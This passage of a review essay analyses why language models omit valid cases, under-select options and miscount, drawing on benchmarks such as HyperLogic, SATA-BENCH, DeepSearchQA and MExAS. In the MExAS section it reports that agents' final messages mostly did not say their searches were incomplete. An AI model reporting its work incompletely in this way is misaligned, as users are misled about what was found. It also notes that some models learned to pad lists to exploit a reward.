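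| GLM-5.3 | 45.6% | 67.2% | 41.4% | 16.7% | 2.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.6% | 73.2% | 44.0% | 16.8% | 2.6 |

The first two columns differ because, under strict scoring, one wrong sub-question fails the whole item. GPT-5.6 Sol got only one sub-question wrong on 70% of the items it failed. GLM-5.3 also reached its output limit without giving a readable answer in 99 of its 585 runs.

Leaving out valid cases and including invalid ones together make up 50% to 64% of each model's errors. Misreading a rule or condition comes next, at 12% to 26%. Less than 8% of each model's errors come from finding the right cases and then miscounting or wrongly combining them, so wrong sets and counts usually result from mistakes made before the final tally.

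Six of the seven models omitted valid cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they included invalid ones. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose percentages correspond to 45 omissions and 54 over-inclusions, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 5's percentages correspond to 78 omissions and 22 over-inclusions. The two models made almost the same number of classified set errors (99 and 100), so Claude Opus 5's tendency toward omission is not just a result of making more errors.

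*HyperLogic* interprets the surplus of omissions as a sign that models rule out possibilities too early, but some surplus could arise even if they don't. A valid case has to pass every rule, so a single mistaken check is enough to exclude it. For example, with ten rules and a 1% chance of error on each check, a model wrongly rejects a valid case 9.6% of the time. It wrongly accepts a near miss, a case that breaks just one rule, only 0.9% of the time, because it has to miss that violation and check the other nine rules correctly. Omissions would then outnumber over-inclusions unless there were more than about ten near misses for every valid case. The paper does not report how many near misses its problems contain, so its figures are better evidence that omissions are more common than of why they are.

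### Larger sets and longer traces

If models miss each case with some fixed probability, they should fail more often on larger sets. To test this, the researchers divided the listing and counting sub-questions at the median size of the correct answer. Large answers were lists of more than six cases or counts above 12.

GLM-5.3 failed 2.3 times as often on large answers as on small ones, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro 1.9 times, Kimi K3 1.5 times and Grok 4.6 1.4 times. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about equally well on both. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, failed less often on large answers, at 0.7 and 0.5 times their error rates on small ones.

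According to the study, the leading models stay accurate as the number of possibilities grows. That would explain equal error rates on small and large answers, but not why GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well on the large ones. Its questions with small answers must have been harder in some other way. Perhaps a small answer often remains after many interacting rules have excluded nearly everything, while a large one can come from choices that don't affect each other. If three people can each take any of four shifts, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and a model can multiply without listing any of them. GPT-5.6 Sol also made few errors in total, so its ratio is less certain.

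The length of the reasoning traces might show whether models omit cases because they stop too soon. The researchers ranked the items by the models' average error rate and divided them into three groups of 65. These are the median trace lengths for the hardest group, in tokens:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73,400 | 9,500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61,600 | 41,400 |
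| Kimi K3 | 43,000 | 30,600 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33,200 | 25,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31,900 | 18,600 |
| GLM-5.3 | 63,700 | 67,800 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 11,900 | 26,400 |

Claude Opus 5's wrong answers fit the idea that it stops too soon, since it used about an eighth as many tokens on them as on its right ones. It was also the only model whose right answers had longer traces than its wrong ones in the easiest group. But Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro reasoned more than twice as long when it was wrong, and omissions make up a slightly larger share of its errors than of Claude's. The trace lengths are also for whole items, which may have failed for reasons other than an omission.

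Rechecking may recover a few missing cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 often rewrote their complete answers several times, producing an estimated 6,400 and 6,800 tokens after the first full draft, about nine times as many as Kimi K3. They also had the lowest ratios of omissions to over-inclusions among the six models that leaned towards omission, while Kimi K3 had the highest. This is weak evidence, because there are few models and they differ in many other ways. Even the two that rechecked most left out valid cases more than twice as often as they included invalid ones.

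### Exam questions with several right options

In *HyperLogic*, a model may omit a case because it never finds that case. On LogiHard, Liu and colleagues' benchmark of rebuilt exam questions, a model can omit answers after solving the underlying problem.

Suppose the original question asks how many rosters there are, and its four options become the statements I "three", II "four", III "five" and IV "six". The new options could be:

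| New option | True or false |
|---|---|
| A. Only II is correct | True |
| B. I or II is correct | True |
| C. IV is not correct | True |
| D. III or IV is correct | False |
| E. None of the four is correct | False |

The complete answer is A, B and C. The program can derive this from the original answer key, and so can a model that has worked out that there are four rosters. If that model answers only A, it has omitted two correct options even though it solved the puzzle. The prompt's instructions were to select all the correct options, of which there might be one or more.

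Across the twelve models, accuracy was 31.2% on questions with one correct option and 12.4% on questions with two or more. If a model judged each option separately and was equally likely to misjudge true and false ones, it would score the same on both kinds of question. The drop therefore suggests that models are more likely to miss a true option than to accept a false one.

However, the two kinds of question also differ in difficulty. In the easiest version of the test, the program can write only one true option, of the form "only II is correct", so every question has exactly one correct option. Questions with two or more correct options need options that use "or" or "not". In the hardest version, accuracy was 52.1% for "only II" options and 33.4% for options that combine two negations, so some of the drop probably comes from the wording.

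The traces behind the 58.3% of responses that stopped early provide more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues give the example of a puzzle about which day of the week each of five cars must stay off the road. Claude Opus 4.6 ruled out the other days and correctly concluded that today was Thursday. It then wrote that options B, D and E were all true. But it reconsidered what the question was asking, decided that B was the most direct answer, and gave only B.

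The researchers also classified 408 failures by hand, allowing more than one label for each:

| Type of failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged one of the original statements | 86 | 21.1% |
| Failed to turn those judgements into the right set of options | 367 | 89.9% |
| Wrote the final answer wrongly | 9 | 2.2% |

The main text describes the middle group as failures to combine judgements, while the appendix describes all 367 as under-selection. These claims differ because a model can also combine its judgements wrongly by selecting too many options, and the appendix mentions one such case. The study gives no total for over-inclusions, so it does not establish what share of the errors are omissions.

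One of the examples also casts doubt on the labels. The question asked which statement most effectively challenges a scholar's claim that smoking and drinking may not shorten life. The answer key accepts only statement II, which says that the groups who abstain also have poor diets. Claude Opus 4.6 also classified statement III, which says that smoking and drinking cause deadly cancers, as a challenge to the claim, so it rejected the option "not III and not IV". The researchers counted this as a failure to combine correct judgements, but the rejection was consistent with the model's judgement of statement III, which differed from the key. When the original question asks for the best of several reasonable answers, the others can still be true, so some apparent omissions may be defensible readings.

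The comparison with people has weaknesses too. The volunteers' score fell only from 84.0% on the original questions to 79.5% on the rebuilt ones, but they answered the same 30 items in both forms, so anyone who saw the original form first would already have worked out which statement was right.

Each model answered at most 60 rebuilt questions. A score of 30% on 60 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points, so most of the differences between models are uncertain. The adaptive procedure also narrows the gaps between the models' percentages, because it gives stronger models harder questions. But the fall in accuracy is too large for these problems to explain. Accuracy also fell outside logic exams, from 89.8% to 42.9% when the researchers rebuilt 128 questions from MMLU.

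### Select-all-that-apply questions

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models more often select too few or too many options on 1,604 questions. Each question has at least two correct options, and the prompt included this information. The questions cover reading comprehension, news, toxic language, biomedicine, law and event classification. Most test comprehension or knowledge more than multi-step reasoning, but they show whether the tendency to leave out valid answers extends beyond logic puzzles.

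The last column below is the average number of options chosen minus the number that were correct. A negative figure means the model chose too few.

| Respondent | Precision | Recall | Difference in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (thinking) | 83.9% | 86.3% | +0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 (thinking) | 84.6% | 83.3% | −0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 |
| o3 | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.6% | 72.4% | −0.57 |
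| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 |
| People without expertise | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 |

Of the 20 models that reasoned before answering, 18 chose too few options on average, though the shortfall was negligible for the best of them. Seven smaller models fell further short, but this may be partly because the researchers took their answers from first-token probabilities, counting every option above a threshold.

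For the larger models, this is good evidence of a bias toward rejecting options. The test has more wrong options than right ones, so a model that was equally likely to misjudge either kind would choose too many. Most of the models chose too few, and the shortfall grew as the number of correct options rose.

A model with a difference close to zero can still leave out correct options. GPT-4.1 missed about 14% of the correct options, and about 14% of the options it chose were wrong, so the two errors cancelled out. It got the whole set right on only 40% of the questions.

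People also chose too few options, and fell short by more than most of the leading models did. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' conclusion that people do not share the models' tendency to stop early. But the two groups of people are hard to compare, because the non-experts in *SATA-BENCH* had low precision as well as low recall, and many of the questions needed specialist knowledge.

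Xu and colleagues then told three models how many options were correct on each question. The share of fully correct answers rose from 33.0% to 54.0%, and the shortfall shrank from 0.25 options to 0.08. Much of the difficulty was therefore in deciding how many options to choose. Knowing the number also stops a model from choosing too many, so the improvement does not measure omission alone. When the researchers instead gave the average number for the whole test, the share of fully correct answers fell to 27.3%.

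### Sets that models recall or write themselves

A model that isn't given a list of options has to produce the valid cases itself. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asks models about facts on which documented accounts differ and tests whether they recall every account without looking anything up. The best open-weight model with more than a trillion parameters recalled every account 52.4% of the time, while open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5.5%.

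Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete recall by 14.0 percentage points. In two cases, however, a model that had given both accounts without reasoning settled on one as the consensus after reasoning and left out the other. These measures count only omissions, so they cannot show whether models omit accounts more often than they invent them.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how often models leave out valid answers with how often they include invalid ones when writing sets of acceptable answers for tests. In a collection from real use, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions by ten to one. Part of that gap may come from later review, because reviewers can spot and remove a wrong answer more easily than they can notice a missing one.

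### Searches for every answer

AI agents that search the web or large collections of documents also have to return complete sets of answers. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 900 web research questions, most of which require a list as the answer. For one question, the agent must find every country with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%.

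The researchers put each response into one of four groups: exactly right, entirely wrong, incomplete, or complete with extra answers. They published the other three percentages but not the share of incomplete responses, which is what remains after subtracting them from 100:

| System | Exactly right | Incomplete | Complete with extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
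| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 56.6% | 20.8% | 9.9% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9% | 22.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.0% | 21.2% | 4.2% |

Every system gave incomplete responses more often than complete ones with wrong answers added. The difference was modest for the two best systems, but incomplete responses were four to five times as common for the two weakest in the table. This comparison exaggerates the tendency to leave answers out, because the researchers count a response that both misses answers and includes wrong ones only as incomplete. Gupta and colleagues report that agents sometimes stopped before finding the more obscure answers and sometimes added doubtful ones to be safe.

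Newer agents vary more in the direction of their errors. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, asked three of them to find every relevant document in collections of 4,600 to 291,000. The researchers knew which documents were relevant, usually about 5% of the total. Each agent completed 100 searches, each on a random half of a collection:

| Agent | Precision | Recall | Recall ÷ precision |
|---|---|---|---|
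| GPT-6.1 Sol, using Codex | 64.9% | 62.8% | 0.97 |
| GPT-6 Astra, using Codex | 65.0% | 69.6% | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, using Claude Code | 60.9% | 81.9% | 1.34 |

The last column is only approximate because these figures are averages over ten different tasks. It suggests that GPT-6.1 Sol returned about the right number of documents, although more than a third of them were wrong and it missed more than a third of the relevant ones. Claude Opus 5.5 returned too many. The agent that missed the least also over-included the most, which is the opposite of Claude Opus 5's tendency on *HyperLogic*.

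A model can wrongly reject about as many documents as it wrongly accepts and still have a strong tendency to reject. With 5% of documents relevant, GPT-6.1 Sol's figures imply that it missed 37% of the relevant documents and wrongly returned only about 2% of the irrelevant ones. The two counts are nearly equal because there are 19 irrelevant documents for every relevant one. Some caution is reasonable when relevant documents are so rare, since an agent that wrongly accepted 10% of the irrelevant ones would return nearly two of them for every relevant document in the collection.

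The two kinds of agent also searched differently. One task was to find every statement that contradicted its accompanying passage in a collection of 290,956 pairs, about 11,600 of which qualified. GPT-6.1 Sol looked at 295 examples, wrote rules based on features such as negation and dates, and ran them over the whole collection. Almost 99% of the pairs never appeared in the text it read. It returned 3,260 pairs, of which 2,057 were right, a recall of 17.7%.

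Claude Opus 5.5 divided the same collection into 179 batches and gave them to smaller models to read. The smaller models marked 5,161 pairs as uncertain, and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted all 5,161 after inspecting 30. Its recall was 79.7% and its precision 54.9%, so it returned about 17,000 pairs, nearly 50% more than the true number. The other agent returned less than a third of the true number.

The agents left out many relevant documents because they had never seen them, whereas in logic puzzles the whole problem is in the prompt. On small samples of 100 documents, half of them relevant, all three agents reached an F1 of 93% to 94%. In the large collections, agents returned 91% of the relevant documents when they had seen at least half the text. On three of the tasks, the Codex agents had never seen 84% to 98% of the documents they missed.

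The agents that relied on rules missed a larger share of the valid documents in larger collections. When the collections grew from a tenth of their full size to full size, GPT-6.1 Sol's recall fell from 80.0% to 48.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 84.3% to 53.1%, while precision changed little. So the Codex agents did return too few documents at full size. Claude Opus 5.5's recall fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%.

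Users often would not have known that anything was missing. In 184 of 200 runs on the half-size collections, the Codex agents' final messages contained no mention that the search was incomplete. In 72 of its 100 runs, Claude Opus 5.5's output included a warning that its results might be incomplete.

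## Why is it harder to list a set than to judge its members?

A model can leave a valid case out of its answer because it wrongly rejects the case or because it never considers it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* separates these possibilities by giving the same model two tasks: judging whether each case belongs to the set, one at a time, and listing the whole set in one answer. If the model accepts a valid case in the first task but omits it in the second, it has failed to list a case it can recognize.

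The main test uses 240 lists of 15 English words, each paired with one of four rules: the word must contain a double letter, have at least eight letters, contain "th", or end in "s". A program applies the rule to find the exact correct set, which has about five words on average. The prompt for the listing task shows all 15 words, so the model doesn't have to remember any.

### Choosing items and choosing to stop

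A model writes a list from left to right. After each item it either adds another or stops, and the choice depends on what it has already written. For a list of three items, the probability is:

P(list) = P(first item) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × P(stop, given all three)

The judging task has nothing like the last factor, because the researchers decide which candidates to ask about.

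Suppose a model writes only valid items and never repeats one, but has a 10% chance of stopping after each item. If the set has five members, it will list 4.1 of them on average, a recall of 82%. If the set has 20 members, it will list 8.8, a recall of 44%. Its precision is 100% in both cases, so stopping too early reduces only recall, and reduces it more for larger sets. By contrast, a model that misses each member with the same probability has the same average recall whatever the size of the set.

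*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) examines how models choose the next item when listing answers to a question, such as the cities in a country. The models first recall all the answers and then suppress those they have already written. This explains how a model avoids repeating itself, but not what makes it stop listing.

### How large is the gap?

These are the F1 scores on the word lists, for models that answered at once without reasoning:

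| Model | Judging | Listing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.599 | 0.259 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.657 | 0.405 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.761 | 0.475 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.769 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.567 | 0.439 | 0.128 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.676 | 0.485 | 0.190 |

Larger Qwen models did better at both tasks, but the gap between the tasks stopped shrinking after 7 billion parameters. The gap varied between model families and was only 0.04 for Mistral-7B. It also varied with the wording of the listing prompt, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30 across four versions for Qwen2.5-14B.

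The models were not especially good at judging these words, so some of their listing errors could come from misapplying the rule. A second test largely removes that problem by using lists of whole numbers and rules such as "is prime" or "is divisible by 3". The Qwen models scored an F1 of 0.94 to 1.00 when judging the numbers, but only 0.66 to 0.79 when listing those that fit the rule.

The word lists don't support the researchers' claim that omission is the dominant error. In one run, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 5.5 words when the correct answer averaged 4.9. Its F1 of 0.417 implies that roughly two of its words were right, so it missed almost three valid words and added more than three wrong ones. The smallest model had a different problem, since 42% of what it wrote was not on the list.

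When listing, the models still left out many valid words that they would have accepted if asked. The three larger Qwen models accepted about 95% to 98% of the valid words when asked about them one at a time, but a single list, sampled with some randomness, contained only 38% to 59% of them. The lists also included words that broke the rule. Stopping too early would explain only the omissions.

### Do the models know the rule?

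In a control experiment, the researchers asked models to write the rule as a short Python function instead of listing the words, then ran each function on the same 15 words. The resulting sets had an F1 of 0.999 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.978 for the 7B model and 0.999 for the 14B model. The 3B model scored 0.259 when it listed the words itself.

The models had therefore understood the rule, and their low listing scores came from errors in applying it. But the prompt in this control states the rule, so the model only has to restate it in code. On the harder tier of *HyperLogic*, where models have to work out the rules from texts that average 8,700 Chinese characters, no model got more than 16% of the problems right by answering directly. Letting the models write and run code raised every score by 17 to 40 points, but the best result was 57%, even with a library of logic tools. Code can do the listing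 for a model, but it doesn't help if the model has misread the rules.

Another comparison shows more precisely where listing goes wrong. The researchers asked Qwen models to label all 15 words "yes" or "no" in one answer, and then collected the words labelled "yes":

| Model | Free list | Labels for every word | One question per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.405 | 0.471 | 0.646 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.475 | 0.590 | 0.734 |
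| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.483 | 0.714 | 0.718 |

For the largest model, labelling every word in one answer worked almost as well as answering 15 separate questions. Nearly all of its gap between judging members and listing the set came from writing a free list. The smaller models also had trouble handling many words in one answer.

When a model labels words instead of listing the valid ones, it no longer has to decide when to stop, but it also handles invalid words differently. In a free list, the model has to skip any invalid words before the next valid one without writing anything about them. When labelling, it writes a verdict on each word. The improvement could come from either change.

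Two other results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in skipping invalid candidates. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), small models had to list every record of a city and its score in a passage of about 10,000 tokens. There were up to ten records, all of which belonged on the list. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B gave a complete and correct list for 297 of 300 passages, and Gemma-4-E4B did so for 229. Qwen2.5-14B also listed numbers well when it could generate them from a rule, such as those between 20 and 80 that are divisible by 3 or 5. Its recall was 93% and its precision 99%, although the sets averaged ten numbers, twice the size of the word sets. The models evidently can write complete lists of ten items without stopping early. But the tasks differ in other ways, so the need to skip invalid candidates is only a plausible explanation.

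### What reasoning changes

The results so far are for models that answered in a single pass, but the researchers also tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning off and then with reasoning on at low effort. One task was to write a test suite, a program that runs other programs on chosen inputs and checks their outputs. The set here is all the correct programs for a given problem, and the suite defines it by accepting some programs and rejecting others.

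| Task | Model | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | GPT-5.1 | 0.259 | 0.008 |
| Word lists | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Test suites | GPT-5.1 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| Test suites | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.274 | 0.096 |

On the word lists, reasoning closed GPT-5.1's gap to within the margin of error. A model that reasons can go through the words one by one before it writes its list, much as it does when it labels them. On the test suites, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 a great deal but not GPT-5.1, whose gap grew. That increase could be chance, because the comparison used only 80 programming problems.

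This limits what the study can explain about harder problems. The models in the main *HyperLogic* test reasoned at their highest settings, and most still omitted more cases than they wrongly included, so a lack of room to check candidates can't fully explain their difficulty. In those problems, a model has to construct the candidates itself, and each must satisfy many rules at once.

The test suites had high precision but low recall. The researchers ran each suite on a pool of 1,560 correct programs and 904 incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-72B's suites accepted only 42% of the correct programs, but 95.5% of the programs they accepted were correct. The same model had an F1 of 0.895 when it judged the programs directly.

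The suites rejected correct programs because some of their checks were wrong. Early stopping can't be the reason, since a suite that ended too soon would contain fewer checks and so would accept more programs. Of 164 suites by Qwen2.5-14B, 115 ran properly but rejected even the reference solution because of a faulty check. For example, the suite for a task about separating groups of parentheses required the program to report an error on malformed input, which the task had never mentioned.

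Replacing the faulty expected outputs with those of the reference solution raised the share of usable test suites from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still caught about 95% of the incorrect programs. The model had chosen useful inputs to test but had often worked out the wrong outputs for them. This repair requires a program known to be correct, which the user may not have.

### Why review misses omissions

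Checking each entry on a list can expose wrong entries but not missing ones. Suppose a model lists {2, 3, 5}, and the true set is either {2, 3, 5} or {2, 3, 5, 7}. All three listed numbers belong in either case, so checking them can't show whether the list is complete. To find the omission, a reviewer has to think of 7, which the model failed to do. A reviewer who knew that the set had four members would know that one was missing, but would still have to work out which number it was.

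The researchers tested this by planting errors in answer keys. Each key listed words with a given meaning, taken from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by sense. The researchers left some keys intact, added two wrong words to others, and removed two valid words from the rest. They then asked models to correct the keys.

| Reviewer | Wrong words found | Missing words found | Words added to each intact key |
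|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models found wrong words six to seven times as often as missing ones. The largest found more of the missing words, but it also added more than five words to keys that needed none. Some of those additions may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks. The models also removed one or two valid words from each intact key, so some of their success at finding wrong words came from removing words freely.

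GPT-5.1 then reviewed keys for the word-and-rule lists, where all 15 candidates were in the prompt. It found 94% of the wrong words and 64% of the missing ones, but it also removed something from 64% of the intact keys and added something to 54%. The researchers subtracted these rates and got a net score of 30 points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 could be due to chance. The subtraction is crude, because adding some word to an intact key is not the same as finding a particular missing word. Still, omissions were harder to find by both the raw rates and the net scores. The reviewer didn't have to think of the missing words here, so it must also have been bad at checking the list.

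### Omissions in real use

The study also reports on a school assessment system with 43,227 scored items written by ten models. Its fill-in questions need a key that contains every acceptable answer. Among 2,586 failures on open questions, a commercial AI evaluator attributed 316 to answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in it. For all ten models, it attributed more failures to missing answers than to wrong ones.

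The evaluator is too unreliable for that ratio to count as a measurement. When it rechecked fill-in questions that it had failed, it failed only 25% of them again, and nobody independently checked how it classified the errors. Models also reviewed each key before it was used. Over the rounds of review, wrong entries became rarer and omissions more common, as expected from the planted-error results, so the review probably accounts for part of the ratio.

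Using one model's incomplete key to reward another in training can make the second model less accurate. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B to name a number that fits a rule. They rewarded one copy using an exact key and the other using a nearly complete key written by Qwen2.5-14B. On new rules, the first copy was right 97.2% of the time and the second 95.3%. The difference was small, but the copy trained on the exact key did better in all six pairs of runs.

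For synonyms, the written key contained only about half the words in WordNet, and the difference was 18.5 points. That figure probably overstates the harm, because the researchers scored both models against WordNet and had trained one of them on it.

### Why sampling and checking failed

If a model judges better than it lists, it should be able to repair its own lists. The researchers had each model write ten varied lists, combined them, and asked the same model to judge every candidate. They had predicted that this would close the gap. It did not beat a single list by any clear margin at any of the four sizes:

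| Model | F1 of one list | Recall of ten lists combined | F1 after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.169 | 43% | 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.229 | 55% | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.192 | 52% | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.168 | 49% | 0.143 |

The checking step can't add a word that is missing from all ten lists, so recall could not exceed the figures in the middle column. The models were also poor at judging their own suggestions. For Qwen2.5-72B, 4.5% of the combined words counted as correct, and checking raised this to only 9.4%.

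The paper labels these as results for the word-and-rule lists, but they are almost certainly from the synonym task, because the scores for one list are close to those on synonyms and far below the 0.26 to 0.48 on the word-and-rule lists. Together, 16 word-and-rule lists contained 71% to 84% of the valid words. The failure may therefore be specific to sets that a model has to recall, and checking might work better when the model is given all the candidates.

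### What could make a model stop early?

Researchers have suggested that models stop early because they are trained mostly on questions with one answer. Liu and colleagues argue that models have learned to treat the first correct answer as the end of the task, and Xu and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis. Neither group trained a model to test the idea. Liu and colleagues note that two successive Qwen models stopped early at similar rates although the newer one was somewhat better at the task, but many explanations would fit that result.

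*Judging Is Not Enumerating* comes closer to a test by comparing Qwen2.5-7B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Given the same prompt, the two versions listed words about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.384 before the training and 0.382 after. Their lists averaged 8.5 words before and 6.8 after, while the correct lists averaged 4.9. The training shortened the lists without making them less accurate, so it does not explain this model's low score. But neither version listed too few words on average, so the comparison can't show why other models do.

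In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) used different rewards to train two copies of Qwen3-8B to suggest diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, where several diagnoses could be valid. One copy earned a reward for a single valid diagnosis, and the other for each valid diagnosis in a set of three. When asked for three diagnoses, the original model got 31% of them right, the copy trained on single answers got 67%, and the copy trained on sets got 79%.

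Rewarding whole sets worked best, as the single-answer explanation predicts. But single-answer training more than doubled the original score, so it did not damage the model's ability to give several answers. Because the prompt fixed the number of answers at three, the experiment also did not test when a model stops listing answers. A more direct test would use the same two rewards, penalize wrong entries, and leave the number of answers up to the model.

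Rewards can change how long a list gets. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that some models wrote lists of more than 100 items after training that rewarded having a correct answer in the list but didn't penalise extra ones. The researchers then added a length penalty to discourage this. So a model can learn to stop too late as well as too early, depending on what the reward leaves out.

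*HyperLogic* proposes that models omit cases because they rule out possibilities too soon, but it does not test this explanation. If the explanation is right, a model should also reject many of the omitted cases when asked about them separately. On the word lists, however, the Qwen models accepted almost every valid word.

Xu and colleagues found a different result with select-all-that-apply questions. When they prompted three models to go through the options one by one, the average shortfall grew from 0.25 options to 0.64, and precision rose slightly. A model that considers every option cannot stop early, so these models must have been rejecting valid options. Early stopping and overly strict judging can both produce short lists, and the main cause may differ between tasks.

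A third possibility is that models avoid long answers. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to measure this by asking for answers with several specified parts and counting how many appear. The count shows whether a model leaves parts out, but not whether length is the reason.

The word lists are evidence against this explanation, at least for short answers. A complete answer needed only about five words, and the models did better when they had to write more. In one version, the models marked each of the 15 words "true" or "false" in a fixed format, so they didn't have to decide when to stop either. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's F1 from 0.396 to 0.528, still well below its judging score of 0.761. None of these experiments covers sets with hundreds of members, where the length of a complete answer would matter.

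## Why do models miscount items that are in front of them?

A model can miscount items even when it doesn't have to find them or decide which ones qualify. If a prompt asks how many items are in the list "beach, door, window", for example, a wrong answer can only be a counting error. Few errors in *HyperLogic* were of this kind, but simple lists let researchers study counting on its own.

### Why counting is hard in a single step

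A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates the vectors, partly through attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. If the model has to answer immediately, it predicts the answer from the last token's vector, so that vector must already contain the count.

A person counts by adding one for each item. A model that did this inside its network would need a new layer for every addition, and a long list has more items than the network has layers. So the model has to combine the items in parallel. Standard attention does this by taking a weighted average, which is the same for a hundred identical vectors as for ten.

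Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, work out how a single attention layer can get around this when it counts the spaces in a text. The layer also attends to an end marker that appears only once. If the marker gets γ times the weight of one space, and the text contains only *n* spaces, then:

share of attention on the spaces = *n* / (*n* + γ)

The share grows with every space, but by less each time. With γ = 10, it rises by 0.076 between one space and two, but only 0.0008 between 100 and 101. A larger γ makes the steps more even but shrinks the early ones, so the model has to magnify them more to tell neighbouring counts apart. Shaffy and colleagues prove that if the output is a single number rounded to the nearest integer, the lengths of the model's vectors must grow in proportion to the longest text it can count.

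Layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard length, slows this growth to the ¾ power of the text length if it is placed after attention and has a learned scale. If it is placed before attention and has no learned scale, it imposes a maximum count that increasing the vector length cannot raise.

Language models give a count by choosing a token rather than rounding a number. With this kind of output, the vectors can stay the same length, but in the researchers' constructions the gap between the scores of neighbouring counts shrinks as the maximum count grows. The proofs also cover only one simplified layer, and they show that workable settings exist without showing that training will find them. They explain why large counts are hard to tell apart, but not why a particular model fails at 50.

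Keeping a running tally makes counting much easier. If a model writes "1 beach, 2 door, 3 window", each number depends only on the previous one, and the last number is the answer. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) had three open models enumerate short lists before giving a count. Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B were right 98% to 100% of the time with this method. OLMo 2-32B got almost none of these lists right when it answered directly, but enumeration raised its accuracy to 100% on lists of even length and 97% on lists of odd length.

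### How far can models count?

A tally is less useful when the items are identical, because the model can't tell which item it has reached. In May 2026, Dai and Fan introduced a test that uses such sequences, called Stable Counting Capacity, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. They asked models how many a's were in "a, a, a, …" and lengthened the sequence until the answers became unreliable. At each target length, a model received 16 sequences with lengths within 20% of the target and passed if its average error was below 5% of the target.

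The revised version of *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) counts only exact answers as correct. It tests each length once, starting from a single item, and tells the model to return only an integer. Tools are off, so the model can't count with code. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it is wrong more often than right, so one early mistake doesn't determine the result.

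The revision covers 205 models. Whenever the output limit did not cut a test short, the model eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, by Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. These are the capacities of some newer models that can run with reasoning on or off:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
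| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 41 | 51 |

Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Gemini 3.1 Pro 518 and Grok 4.6 226. Newer models are not reliably better; Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than 4.6. The median capacity was 35 for models released in 2023 and 56 for those released in 2026, though the 2023 group had only four models. Over the same period, the median context window (the most text a model can take in) grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. The test did not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so the best current models may count higher.

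Most models go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong over a narrow range of lengths. Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time at 313 items, but at most 20% of the time at 345. Two tests of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

The format of the sequence also matters. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the a's, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Replacing commas with spaces lowered the capacity of 15 of the 16 models that Dai and Fan tested in several formats. But differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity, and differences between formats for only 6%.

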